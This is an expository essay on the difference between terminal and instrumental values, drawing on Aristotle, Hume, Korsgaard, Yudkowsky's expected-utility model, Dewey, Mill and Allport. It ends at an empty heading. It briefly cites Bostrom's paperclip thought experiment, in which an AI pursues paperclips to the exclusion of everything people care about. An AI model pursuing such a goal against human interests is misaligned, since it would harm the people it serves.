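# Terminal and instrumental values in human minds, and whether reflection can separate them

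## The two kinds of value and the question about reflection

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants because of what they expect it to lead to. Philosophers also call terminal values "ends" or "final values", and instrumental values "means". A bus ticket is an instrumental value for almost everyone, because they want it only for the journey. The pleasure of hearing a favourite song is a plausible terminal value, because most listeners could not name a further purpose it serves. Much of what people want is a mixed value, which is both terminal and instrumental. Someone may cook because they enjoy it and because they have to eat, and may love a friend who also drives them to work.

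The labels describe a person's reasons for wanting a thing, so the same thing can be terminal for one person and instrumental for another. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the example of a student who studies only to gain a professional qualification. Good grades are the student's means and a job is the end, but the job is probably also a means to an income or social standing. A value can thus be terminal relative to the goals that serve it and still serve a further goal. In the strict sense, a value is terminal only if the person wants it at least partly for its own sake.

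A simple check, the removal test, is to consider whether the person would still want the thing if it no longer led to anything else they want. The bus ticket fails. The friend passes if the friendship is real, though the person may miss the lifts to work. Mixed values typically pass like this, with some of their appeal gone, so a plain yes or no leaves out part of the answer.

### Why wanting has to stop somewhere

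The oldest argument for terminal values is that without them people would never begin to want anything. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, held that people cannot choose everything for the sake of something else, because the chain would never end and desire would be "empty and vain". Some two thousand years later, Hume made the same argument through a series of questions in *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals*. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If he is then asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but he can give no reason why he wants pleasure.

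The argument rests on a premise Hume states a few pages earlier, that if people were wholly indifferent to an end, they would be equally indifferent to the means. A purely instrumental want therefore gets all its force from the want it serves. If that want is also purely instrumental, it has no force of its own to pass on, and adding more such wants doesn't help. Similarly, if each person in a line will pay a bill only after the next person has paid, nobody pays, even if the line is endless. Since people do want things, some want in each sequence must get its force in another way. As Hume put it, "Something must be desirable on its own Account".

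This argument does not show that every sequence stops in the same place. Aristotle concluded that happiness is the end of all action, but he needed separate reasons for that and allowed that there might be several final ends. The man in Hume's example ends at pleasure and pain, yet on the same page Hume counts virtue as an end too, desirable "without Fee or Reward". Nor does the argument identify anybody's terminal values, since the man may be mistaken about his own motives. Aristotle and Hume also don't consider circles, in which health serves work, work brings money and money buys health. Ruling out infinite sequences does not rule out circles, although a circle has the same problem, since each thing in it is still valued only for the sake of the next.

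Aristotle also saw that two groups are not enough. He ranked wealth and flutes lowest, because people choose them only for the sake of something else. Above them he put honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues, which people would want even "if nothing resulted from them" but also pursue for the sake of happiness. These are mixed values, and the quoted words are the removal test that they pass. He ranked happiness highest, because people always choose it for itself and never for anything further.

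Two chapters earlier, Aristotle remarked that people seem to pursue honour to reassure themselves of their own merit, which is why they want it from people of good judgement who know them. That makes honour sound like a means of getting evidence of merit. The same person can also want honour for itself, and an onlooker who saw only the pursuit could not tell how much of it each motive explained. The phrase "for the sake of happiness" can also cover parts of happiness as well as means to it. A pleasant evening, for example, is more a part of a happy life than a means to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) suggests that a part may take its value from a whole without being a means to it.

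### Wanting a thing, and the thing's being good

Aristotle's claim that wealth is merely useful is consistent with a miser wanting it for its own sake, because Aristotle was judging what is worth wanting, while the miser is only an example of what somebody wants. People discussing value easily confuse the two, partly because "intrinsic value" has been used to mean both, as well as a third idea.

The standard attempt to clear this up is *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983). Korsgaard argued that philosophers had merged two separate contrasts. One is between ends, which people value for their own sake, and means, which they value for the sake of something else. The other is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it gets from another source. Opposing "intrinsic" to "instrumental", as is usual, takes one term from each pair. She argued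 that this leads to the mistaken view that anything good because it is pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. Kant's treatment of happiness shows that an end can be extrinsically good. People value happiness for its own sake, but Kant held that it is good only when accompanied by a good will.

Korsgaard's contrast between ends and means concerns how people value things, while her contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic concerns how things have value. Readers discuss this mismatch under Pakaluk (2007), *Distinguished Distinctions*. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, likewise remark that she does not clearly separate being valued from being valuable. Separating the two leaves three ideas to distinguish. A person can want a thing for its own sake. A thing can be good for its own sake, so that it merits being an end. And a thing can be good because of its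 internal nature alone, whatever its surroundings or history.

*Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007) gives several cases in which the way people value a thing doesn't match the value it has. Besides the miser, there is a child who loves a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although the bear has no value. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers and began to value it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen use a dress that belonged to Princess Diana to distinguish being good for its own sake from being good because of its internal nature. They argue that the dress may be valuable for its own sake because Diana owned it, which would not be true of an exact copy.

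An obvious objection is that the dress is only a means for admirers to feel connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that the wish for a connection may help to cause the admirers' attitude without making the attitude itself instrumental. This is a good reply, and it applies to other cases too, because what led a person to value a thing can differ from what they value it for now. Someone who first wanted a thing as a means may have since come to want it as an end.

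Objects of this kind also show where the removal test is imprecise. Langton describes a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, and concludes that he values it neither as a means nor as an end. According to the 2009 post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness*, by contrast, people value mementos non-instrumentally because of the connection they carry, and value that connection in its own right. On either account the ring passes the removal test, because Rudolph could take away everything the ring leads to and still have the marriage it stands for. It would fail the philosopher G. E. Moore's harsher test, which was to imagine a thing existing in absolute isolation and ask whether its existence would be good, because a ring alone in the universe would commemorate nothing.

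The removal test can also err in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. She holds that people value such luxurious instruments for their own sakes, but only on condition that they are useful. If an owner lost all interest in the pan once it could no longer cook, we would wrongly conclude from the test that the owner had valued it only as a means. The test is therefore good evidence of whether a person wants something for its own sake, but it doesn't work well as a definition.

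### Reflection, and why the example is a paperclip

Reflection here means revising one's values in light of true beliefs, knowledge of where the values came from, what one gives up for them, and one's other values. A person reaches reflective coherence when their values are consistent and survive the person's own scrutiny. Idealised extrapolation takes this process further than anyone could in practice, by trying to work out what a person would want if they knew far more and reasoned far better. Ideal-observer theories in ethics rely on a similar idea, as does coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very advanced AI should do.

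Suppose a woman takes a vitamin pill and tends a garden, and believes she does both for her blood pressure. She then learns that neither affects it, and she stops taking the pill but keeps gardening. She has now carried out the removal test in fact rather than in imagination. Unless she gardens merely out of habit, gardening was a mixed value that she had mistaken for a means. Correcting a belief can reveal this only if the belief was false. Money really does buy things, so a person who wonders whether they have come to want it for itself has to imagine whether they would still want it if it bought nothing.

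Philosophers disagree about how much reflection could change. Hume thought that reason can never account for our ultimate ends, which appeal only to sentiment. If he was right, better information directly corrects a person's choice of means, but their ends can change only through feeling. The answer also depends on what goodness is. *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, by Korsgaard, contrasts subjectivism, which identifies good ends by some psychological state such as desire, with objectivism, which holds that being good as an end is a property of the thing. An objectivist can hope that reflection will correct a terminal value much as evidence corrects a belief. A subjectivist has no standard outside the person's psychology, but can still ask whether an end fits with the person's other ends.

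Knowing where a value came from does not settle whether it is terminal or instrumental either. The Alignment Forum entry lists friendship, social status and curiosity among the values that evolution shaped because they helped human ancestors leave descendants. But people do not have genetic fitness as a goal, and they may want these things for their own sake.

Debates about extrapolated values also need an example of something that nobody expects to turn out to be an end, and the usual one is the paperclip. It comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003, in which an AI pursues paperclips to the exclusion of everything people care about. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a page on a community website about rationality and AI, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they seem to carry little danger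 or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A later version of the page, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, describes the AI's goal as something humans would consider "almost worthless". People do want paperclips, but to hold sheets of paper together. That makes paperclips close to a pure instrumental value, with no sentiment or moral weight to complicate the judgment. If honest reflection could leave someone wanting paperclips for their own sake, it is hard to see which means people would reliably stop valuing as ends after reflecting.

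The question about reflection involves three separate questions. The first is whether the distinction between ends and means is clear even in theory. Hume's interrogation suggests that it is, but the pragmatist John Dewey held that an end in one context is a means in another, and that a timeless list of ends is a mistake. The second is whether human minds draw the distinction by keeping track of which things they want for which reasons. According to the Alignment Forum entry, nobody knows whether humans have terminal values that are clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and people cannot fully observe their own values. The third is whether reflection would sort a person's values into the two kinds. These questions can have different answers, because the distinction could be exact in theory but absent from the mind, and a person who had never drawn it might still come to do so by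 reflecting. Reflection would then create the division it seemed to discover, and two people who started out alike might divide their values differently.

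## Formal theory: an exact distinction, and the objection that values form a network

The English word "want" covers both ends and means. A man can want to save his sister's life and want to give her penicillin, and the grammar doesn't show that he wants the penicillin for the sake of saving her. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), which many later LessWrong posts link to, tries to separate ends from means with a small mathematical model.

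He starts with the usual verbal definition, in which an instrumental value depends on its expected consequences and a terminal value does not, and offers a counterexample. If curing his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would leave her untreated, so his wish to save her depends on consequences and would count as instrumental. Yet nobody would conclude that he wanted to save her only because he expected no black hole. The definition confuses whether he cares about her for her own sake with whether anything else could matter more to him.

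### The penicillin model

The model describes an idealised decision-maker with four parts. The first two are a list of outcomes (the sister lives or dies) and a list of actions (give penicillin or withhold it). The third is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good the decision-maker considers it, here 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. The fourth is a set of conditional probabilities, which give the chance of each outcome after each action. The sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it.

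The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

The expected utility of giving penicillin is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The decision-maker picks the action with the higher expected utility and gives the drug.

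This model represents ends in the utility function and beliefs in the probabilities. Suppose the brother comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it cures the disease. If this swaps the two survival chances, giving the drug scores 0.3 and withholding it scores 0.9. His decision reverses, although his utility function has not changed.

Yudkowsky strictly separates utilities, which belong to outcomes, from expected utilities, which belong to actions, like different types in a programming language. He uses this distinction against a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish, and that a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which will not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she still acted on the feeling of importance she attached to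 her decision. But the original claim was that she ranks outcomes only by her own states of mind, while the reply describes her state of mind as she chose. Everyone chooses by way of some mental state, so the reply is true of any choice and doesn't show what she was trying to bring about.

### Why instrumental values vanish and return

This model contains no instrumental values because actions lead straight to complete outcomes. If someone throws a rock that knocks an apple off a branch, the model includes the throw and the apple on the ground, but not the rock's flight, which the thrower could value as a step. It also leaves out the black hole as a separate step, and treats "the sister recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" as a single outcome with very low utility.

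No real planner could work like this. Each action would have to stand for a whole plan, and the number of plans multiplies with every step. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion plans. People avoid most of this work by ruling out whole families of plans together, such as every plan that begins with shooting oneself in the foot. This requires representing how one event leads to another, which brings instrumental values back. If a state B tends to lead to C however one reaches B, then somebody who wants C can first look for a B that leads to C, and then for an action that leads to B. B now has instrumental value, whether C is an end or another step.

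The shortcut works only as long as B leads to C. Getting into a car is normally a good step towards driving to the shop, but not if it involves ripping the door off with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails because of the details it hides. When it fails, the planner should drop the stored estimate and work out the consequences again. On this account, instrumental value only saves calculation, and a mind with unlimited time could do without it.

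A means can therefore guide behaviour reliably without being valued for its own sake. Yudkowsky points out that people open car doors whenever they need to, without caring about open car doors. He is answering people who assume that a creature which cared only about leaving descendants would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake.

### The same distinction as reward and value

Formal models of learning express this with two quantities. The reward of a state is what the state gives now, and its value is the total reward expected from that state on. If R is reward and V is value, then

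V(state) = R(state) + sum over next states of P(next state) × V(next state)

Suppose a woman buys a train ticket, rides along the coast and hears a concert. Paying for the ticket is a small loss, with a reward of −1. She quite likes the ride, which has a reward of 2, and she loves the concert, which has a reward of 10. The ticket certainly gets her onto the train, but the train has only a 0.8 chance of arriving in time. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

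- V(concert) = 10
- V(ride) = 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10
- V(ticket) = −1 + 1 × 10 = 9

| State | Reward | Value | Value minus reward | Value if the concert is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | −1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Ride | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Concert | 10 | 10 | 0 | none |

The terminal part of each value is its reward, and the rest is instrumental. In this chain the ticket is purely a means, the concert is purely an end, and the ride is both. Yet the ride and the concert have the same value, 10. A mind that stored only the values, as brains may partly do, could not tell from them which of the two it wanted purely for its own sake.

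The last column shows the removal test in numbers. Cancelling the concert removes only the link to it and leaves the other rewards unchanged, so the ride keeps its reward of 2 but loses the rest of its value. The ticket is then worth −1 + 2 = 1, and if staying at home is worth 0, she still goes for the ride. If she were indifferent to the ride, the ticket would be worth −1 and she would stay at home. Similarly, in the black hole case, the sister's survival keeps its full reward even when the value of curing her becomes hugely negative. The definition in words could not express this difference between reward and value.

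Unlike rewards, values can't be meaningfully added. The three values sum to 29, but that total counts the concert three times. The woman's total expected reward when she buys the ticket is 9.

This notation also lets us work out the values in the circle of health, work and money. Suppose none of the three has any reward, and each leads to the next with a probability of 0.9. Then V(health) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × V(health), or 0.729 × V(health), so V(health) must be zero. If every step is certain, the equation becomes V(health) = V(health), which is true of any number, but a person going round the circle still collects zero reward.

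A circle with some reward in it is different. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a creature that cares only about eating, for which each meal is also a means of surviving until the next. Its confidence in each further meal is half its confidence in the one before, so later meals add 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, or one meal in total. Eating a meal now is therefore worth two meals to the creature, one terminal and one instrumental, even though the means and the end are the same activity.

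### Whether people keep track of the difference

Yudkowsky suspects that people do not draw the formal distinction themselves, which would limit its use for understanding them. He fears that the brain "does not strongly type" the two kinds of moral belief. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different sorts of belief, the way sights and sounds feel different. Somebody who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is also a means, to human life and happiness. An opponent may also want less crime but value freedom too, either as an end or as a means to something else. Yudkowsky thinks people probably do not store the whole history of how their values arose, and have to reconstruct it by imagining what they would do in various dilemmas, which is easy to get wrong.

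These are one person's observations, and the same essay includes an example that seems to contradict them. A man is about to drive to a supermarket for chocolate when he hears that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's supply. He takes the car keys back out of his pocket and orders a chocolate pizza instead. Yudkowsky remarks that people rarely lose track of plans they have made themselves, so they evidently do keep track of which want serves which, at least in a plan they made a minute ago. Both observations could be true if people keep track only for a short time. They might then not know what purpose a conviction serves if they formed it twenty years ago or adopted it from their parents.

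The comments show how hard it is to tell from outside whether someone values a policy as a means or an end. One reader argued that many supporters of a gun ban treat it as good in itself, since they expect their opponents to prove that guns reduce crime. Another reader had heard the same kind of argument but found this a very strange description of the ban's supporters.

None of this affects the definition. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims only of "a well-functioning mind" that its instrumental goals last no longer than they are useful. The distinction therefore still holds when a person keeps pursuing a means that no longer serves its end. Either their mind has failed to update, or the means has become rewarding in itself.

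### Values that have no common root

In the trip for chocolate, each want serves one other want, and the person abandons the whole plan if the chocolate is gone. Other values are not connected so simply. Suppose a man wants to marry his partner and also wants to make his partner happy, and he expects the marriage to do that. If he learns that marriage would make no difference to his partner's happiness, he still wants both. If he learns that his partner dreads being married, he still wants both, although he can no longer have both. Neither want is simply a means to the other, and there is no apparent third want that both serve.

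Critics of the distinction conclude that values may form a network instead of a hierarchy with ends at the top. The more radical critics suspect that a "terminal" value is only an instrumental value whose purpose the person holding it has not yet found. They argue that people regularly mistake means for ends, and that further thought often reveals a purpose behind the supposed end.

The model can represent the couple. Suppose being married has a reward of 4 for the man and his partner's happiness has a reward of 6. If marrying raises the chance that his partner is happy from 0.5 to 0.8, it brings 4 directly and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 indirectly, for a total of 5.8. If it lowers the chance to 0.2, the total is 4 − 1.8 = 2.2, and he still wants to propose. If his partner's happiness instead has a reward of 20, the same fall subtracts 6, and the total is −2. He should not propose, but the reward for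 being married is still 4, which fits the fact that he would still be sorry. Both wants are ends, and marrying is also a means or an obstacle to his partner's happiness. The definition requires at least one reward but allows several that don't derive from a single root.

Defenders of the distinction reply that several ends can be combined in one utility function, which represents how much of one end a person would give up for another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few consistency rules chooses as if they were maximising such a function. That answers the objection for an idealised agent. Real people may have no settled trade-off between their own wedding and a partner's peace of mind, and writing down a formula would not give them one. The theorem also does not show that two people's functions agree, so the claim that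 people share the same ends and all their conflicts are about means needs separate evidence.

The idea that "terminal" only marks the edge of what someone has examined also came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, where a reader compared people to a chess program that looks a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches. Those positions are terminal only because the program stops calculating there. Since life goes on after any point we can foresee, the reader suggested, perhaps people have only instrumental values. Another reader answered that only a win, a loss or a draw is terminal for a chess player, and that a terminal value is a fact about what an agent prefers, regardless of where its calculation stops.

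The second reader is right about the definition. The score of a position halfway through a game estimates how likely it is to lead to a win, so it can be mistaken and a longer search can correct it, whereas winning is not an estimate of anything further. If every state were like the mid-game positions and there were no win to estimate, all the rewards would be zero and so would all the values, as in the circle of health, work and money. Some human wants must therefore be more than places where a calculation stopped early. But the first reader's comparison is a good reason to be careful about any particular want, because a person who stops at "I just want less crime" may have reached an end or may have stopped thinking, and the two can feel the same to that person.

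A different comment suggested that every state has some terminal value, however slight, because the brain's reinforcement systems attach a little liking or disliking to almost everything. A thing might get a terminal value of 0.0001 because somebody once called it cool. If so, sorting human values into terminal and instrumental ones would be pointless, since nearly all of them would be mixed. The distinction would still be exact, because each value would have a terminal part and an instrumental part.

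The definition does have one problem, at least in its reward-and-value form. Adding up rewards assumes that each state contributes a fixed amount whatever else happens, but the value of many ends depends on what else happens. As another reader pointed out, a brother who wants his sister not to die of an infection in the next few weeks would not be satisfied if she avoided that death because the Earth fell into a black hole first. Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan has the same structure, since its owner values it for its own sake only while it can cook. Suppose a plain pan that works is worth 3, an enamelled pan that works is worth 5, and an enamelled pan that does not work is worth 0. The enamel adds 2 if the pan works and nothing if it doesn't, so it has no fixed reward of its own.

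Yudkowsky's first model avoids this difficulty because it assigns utility only to complete outcomes. One could also repair the second model by assigning a reward to the combination, an enamelled pan that works. Either way, the person then wants a larger arrangement for its own sake, and there may be no exact answer to how much they want each part of it. The theory can represent exactly which whole outcomes a person prefers, but it can divide that preference among separate things only if their contributions are additive.

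### Dewey's continuum of means and ends

John Dewey attacked the idea of fixed ends decades before Yudkowsky described his model. His *Theory of Valuation* (1939) treats means and ends as one continuous series, and *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) had already set out much of the argument. For Dewey, an end is a consequence that people foresee and use to direct what they are doing now. A sailor heads for a harbour, but reaching it begins new activity as much as it ends the old. Dewey also argues that people shot before there were targets, liked some of the results, and later set up targets to make shooting more interesting. He therefore calls ends "redirecting pivots in action", and new ones keep appearing as new activities have new consequences.

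Much of this is compatible with the formal account. Every harbour leads somewhere, just as every state in a chain may have a successor, but a state with a successor can also have a reward. The fact that something always follows what people aim at doesn't mean they want nothing for its own sake, though Dewey sometimes wrote as if it did. Self (1976), in *Inconsistent Presuppositions of Dewey's Pragmatism*, reports that Dewey called "end-in-itself" a self-contradictory term and held that people judge their ends by how well those ends remedy some lack or conflict.

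Dewey's better argument was that nobody can judge an end apart from the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates it with a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log across it is narrow, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. The lake now seems less attractive, and she stays where she is. Dewey thought it irrational to fix one's end before considering what one would have to risk or give up to reach it, and what would follow. He was equally critical of statesmen who think the welfare of their country justifies any measure, because they consider only the one consequence they like.

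Yudkowsky's decision-maker does not make that mistake, because an outcome in his model includes everything that follows from the action. Suppose the lake has a reward of 8, and crossing carries a 0.2 chance of an injury with a reward of −50. If she would reach the lake even when injured, the trip has a value of 8 − 10 = −2, so she turns back. She may like the lake as much as before, and she will go if somebody builds a proper bridge and the bear leaves. The ditch therefore shows that people should not pursue an end regardless of the other consequences, which anyone who uses expected utility already accepts.

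The encyclopedia's other example is harder to fit into the formal model. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits and cares little for style needs a suit for job interviews. As he compares suits, he gives style more weight than he used to. Part of this is ordinary calculation, since a stylish suit may help him get the job. But Dewey held that such deliberation can also make the man prize style more than he did before. The formal model can't represent that change, because it takes the utility function as given and deliberation only finds the action that scores highest. Dewey identified a real gap in the model as an account of people, but he did not show that the distinction is unclear. At any one moment the man could still ask how far he likes style for itself and how far he likes it for what it does for him, although the answer would be different a week later. The encyclopedia similarly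 explains that a quality such as style is intrinsic or instrumental only through how somebody regards it at the time.

The usual reply to Dewey is Aristotle and Hume's argument that a person can't want everything for the sake of something else. Dewey partly agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that judgment eventually comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear", and that without some such attachments deliberation would have nothing to guide it. He added that a person can examine those attachments on another occasion. This seems right, and it means Dewey accepted what the definition requires, that in any given deliberation the person wants some things without deriving them from others. He denied that these must be the same things every time.

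Scholars disagree about whether Dewey abandoned the notion of intrinsic value. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, argues that he refined it instead. Dewey wrote that enjoyments are values in themselves, and that health is an end and a good, though never an "absolute end in itself", because it is one natural good among others in a larger life. He also thought that enjoying something is not enough to make it a value, because a pleasure such as candy can do harm later. On this reading, Dewey's ends look much like mixed values that a person keeps under review. Self reads him as replacing intrinsic value with instrumental value altogether, and objects that asking what a thing is "good for" already presupposes a standard. Observation can show that a knife does not cut, but not that it ought to. A follower of Dewey could answer that the standard comes from people, who make knives because they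 want to cut things. That is a reasonable answer, but it explains the knife's goodness by a want, and one can then ask whether that want is itself good only for something else.

Dewey's continuum also blurs a difference in how people feel about means and ends. He thought the care a person devotes to the means is the true measure of how much they value the end. Such care may be good evidence of how much they value the end, but it is poor evidence that they prize the means. Someone can keep every appointment for a painful treatment and hate each one. The log across the ditch is a way to reach the lake, not part of it, and the walker would happily use a bridge instead.

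### Strategies that harden into goals

A more recent challenge compares values to genes. A plant's genes don't divide into instrumental ones, which help the plant reproduce, and terminal ones, which the others exist to pass on. But a biologist who tried to divide them this way would seem to succeed. The genes for chlorophyll would look terminal, because they hardly ever change while others evolve around them. The classification would also make good predictions, since other genes do evolve in ways that help pass on the genes for chlorophyll. The actual reason some genes hardly change is that they arose early and many later ones came to depend on them, so it is now hard to replace the early genes without breaking the later ones.

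On this analogy, human values grow the same way. A child starts with a few simple wants and finds strategies for satisfying them. The strategies become goals, which require strategies of their own, and these become goals in turn. One could then describe a person's goals by which goals have power over which others and how easily each could be replaced, without supposing that some have a special terminal quality. Someone who had sharply separate ends and means would probably have made themselves that way, perhaps because they believed in the distinction.

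The problem with the biology is that evolution is not an agent, so genes cannot be its cargo or its tools. Many biologists find it more useful to treat each gene as if it promoted its own copies, and a few genes do spread at the expense of the organism that carries them. On that view every gene is cargo, which suggests a network in which every value has some reward of its own, not that the notion of reward is empty.

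A more direct reply is that a false belief can make an instrumental want, like the want for the vitamin pill, mistaken. It cannot do this to a terminal want, such as a liking for the taste of chocolate, although a terminal want may still clash with other wants. This difference does not depend on how entrenched a goal is. A habit of thirty years may be very hard to replace and still depend on a single false belief, and a new pleasure that depends on none may be easy to give up.

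The analogy also implies that strategies regularly harden into goals. If they did, most people would eventually come to love the work they do for money, and many never do. People also sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, even though it served no earlier goal. Hardening may well explain some values, but it cannot be the only way people acquire ends, and the examples do not show how often it happens.

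Defenders of the distinction instead compare a mind to a firm. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others, until there are six layers of management. The firm normally dismisses an employee who no longer contributes, just as a person drops a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose. But some employees are hard to dismiss, and a large staff can pressure the founders or even force them out. This comparison allows for everything the gene analogy gets right about people, while keeping a clear difference between the founders' aims and the jobs they created to serve those aims.

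Those who favour the gene analogy reply that a firm cannot hire people without giving them some influence over its culture, and that a mind likewise cannot adopt a goal without coming to want it a little for its own sake. An ideal planner can adopt a goal purely as a means, as the example of the car door shows, because in the model a means needs no reward to guide action. The mathematics cannot settle whether a human mind can do this on a large scale, with plans that take decades and that it cannot recompute every morning, because that is a question about human psychology.

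The two sides also disagree about whether the hardening is welcome. A firm that began as a small research charity might come to care about profit, publicity and beating its rivals. If its founders could press a button that kept all later growth in the service of their first aims, with no drawbacks, they would have good reason to press it. Capable minds might therefore tend to separate ends sharply from means, even if human beings start out with no such separation. Supporters of the gene analogy see the later goals as richer, because they satisfy the first goals and go far beyond them. They would rather look for compromises between all the goals a person now has. A person deciding whether to press such a button would have to consult their present values, which already include any goals that have hardened so far.

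## Observation and surveys: motives that outlive their purpose, and what people say they value

Philosophers and psychologists described how means become ends long before anyone tested the idea in a laboratory. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), took money as his main example. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than any heap of "glittering pebbles", and that people at first want it only for what it buys. Yet many come to want it for itself. They would rather have it than spend it, and this desire can keep growing even as they lose interest in the things money buys.

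Mill explained this by association. Money regularly brings people things they enjoy, so the thought of money becomes attractive too, eventually even when they have no plans to spend it. He believed that power and fame gain much of their appeal in the same way, but conceded that they may also be naturally pleasant to some degree, which money is not. Money is therefore the better evidence, because a love of fame for its own sake may be innate.

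Mill argued that virtue also starts as a means. People first behave well because it brings them pleasure and especially because it protects them from pain, but some later love virtue so much that they would choose it even on an occasion when it did no good. Mill welcomed this change and wanted people to cultivate the love of virtue as far as they could, because it makes them a blessing to others, whereas the love of money, power or fame often makes them harmful.

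These observations were awkward for Mill, because he also held that happiness is the only thing people want as an end. He answered that money and virtue become "part of" happiness for those who love them, as music and health are for others. Moore objected in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill had fallen into "naked and glaring contradiction", because Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin is neither. Mill could consistently say that the miser enjoys having the coin, but then the miser may want the enjoyment, which would make the coin a means again.

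Mill would have rejected that conclusion, because he thought wanting a thing for itself and finding the idea of it pleasant were two names for the same fact. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, the psychologist William McDougall held that striving comes first and pleasure is mostly incidental, since people sometimes act while clearly expecting more pain than pleasure. If McDougall was right, the miser may enjoy his coins because he wants them. Mill's observation about money doesn't depend on this dispute, since people could come to want money for itself even if happiness is not their only end.

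Habit makes such cases harder to interpret. Mill noted that people often keep doing things from habit after they stop desiring them, and that when a purpose has become habitual, "we often desire it only because we will it". A man who has saved every week for forty years may love money, or he may just be used to saving.

### Allport's sailor, workman and mother

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, used the term "functional autonomy" for his view that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer lives off its seed. He was arguing against Freud and McDougall, who traced all adult motives to a few inborn drives. In McDougall's theory, as Allport described it, a collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly old philanthropist and a mother of many children all get their energy from the parental instinct.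 Allport thought people's goals were far too varied for a few shared drives to explain.

Part of the idea came from another psychologist, Robert Woodworth. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) quote his view that the pursuit of a reward may start a behaviour, but the behaviour runs freely only when "running on its own drive". Allport later made his definition stricter. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote a 1961 version, which requires the tensions in the new motive to be "not of the same kind" as the earlier ones. A sailor who first went to sea for the wages and leaves for a better-paid job in a bank is still serving his old motive, but if he grows rich there and still craves the sea, he has a new one.

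That ex-sailor is Allport's first example. Another is a miser who may have learned thrift when he was poor, and who grows more miserly after the poverty has ended. A third is a good workman who cannot do a slipshod job, even though nobody praises careful work any more and shoddy work would pay better. Allport's most detailed case is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the law and her neighbours' opinion, or dimly hopes for support in old age. With practice she comes to love him. He becomes a criminal and drains her savings, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him.

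The mother's case meets the conditions of the removal test, because all the reasons she started with have gone and the neighbours' opinion now counts against what she does. The workman is nearly as good an example, since his standards cost him money. However, Allport gave no names or histories. He wrote that the sailor "may have" first loved the sea as part of earning a living, and that the miser "perhaps" learned his habits in need. Most readers will know somebody similar, which suggests that such people exist but doesn't show how common they are.

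Some of the examples also have a simpler explanation. Allport mentions students who take a subject because it is compulsory and end up devoted to it for life. They may not have known how interesting it was. The subject would then have been highly rewarding all along, and taking the course would have corrected the value they assigned to it. They would have discovered a new end, rather than coming to value a means as an end. The sailor, too, may have loved the sea from his first voyage. This explanation works much less well for the miser, because there is so little to discover about a coin.

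Allport knew that such stories were not enough, so he added nine groups of findings, many about behaviour that outlasts its cause. One researcher twice coated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, which made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, they were still doing this more than untreated rats, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Other rats had learned a long, difficult path to a goal, and for a time they kept taking it even after they had learned an easy one. In industry, workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended. But the rats that kept taking the long path may not have liked it, and may have been acting from habit, like Mill's saver. Later studies of learning explain such habits without assuming a new end.

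Allport's remarks on phobias are more relevant to reflection. He cites W. E. Leonard, who traced an intense phobia back to an early fright from a locomotive and got no relief from knowing this. Understanding where a motive came from evidently doesn't always weaken it. But Leonard did not value his fear, so we can't tell from his case whether something a person does value would also persist once they understood its origin.

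### Why nobody longs to get dressed

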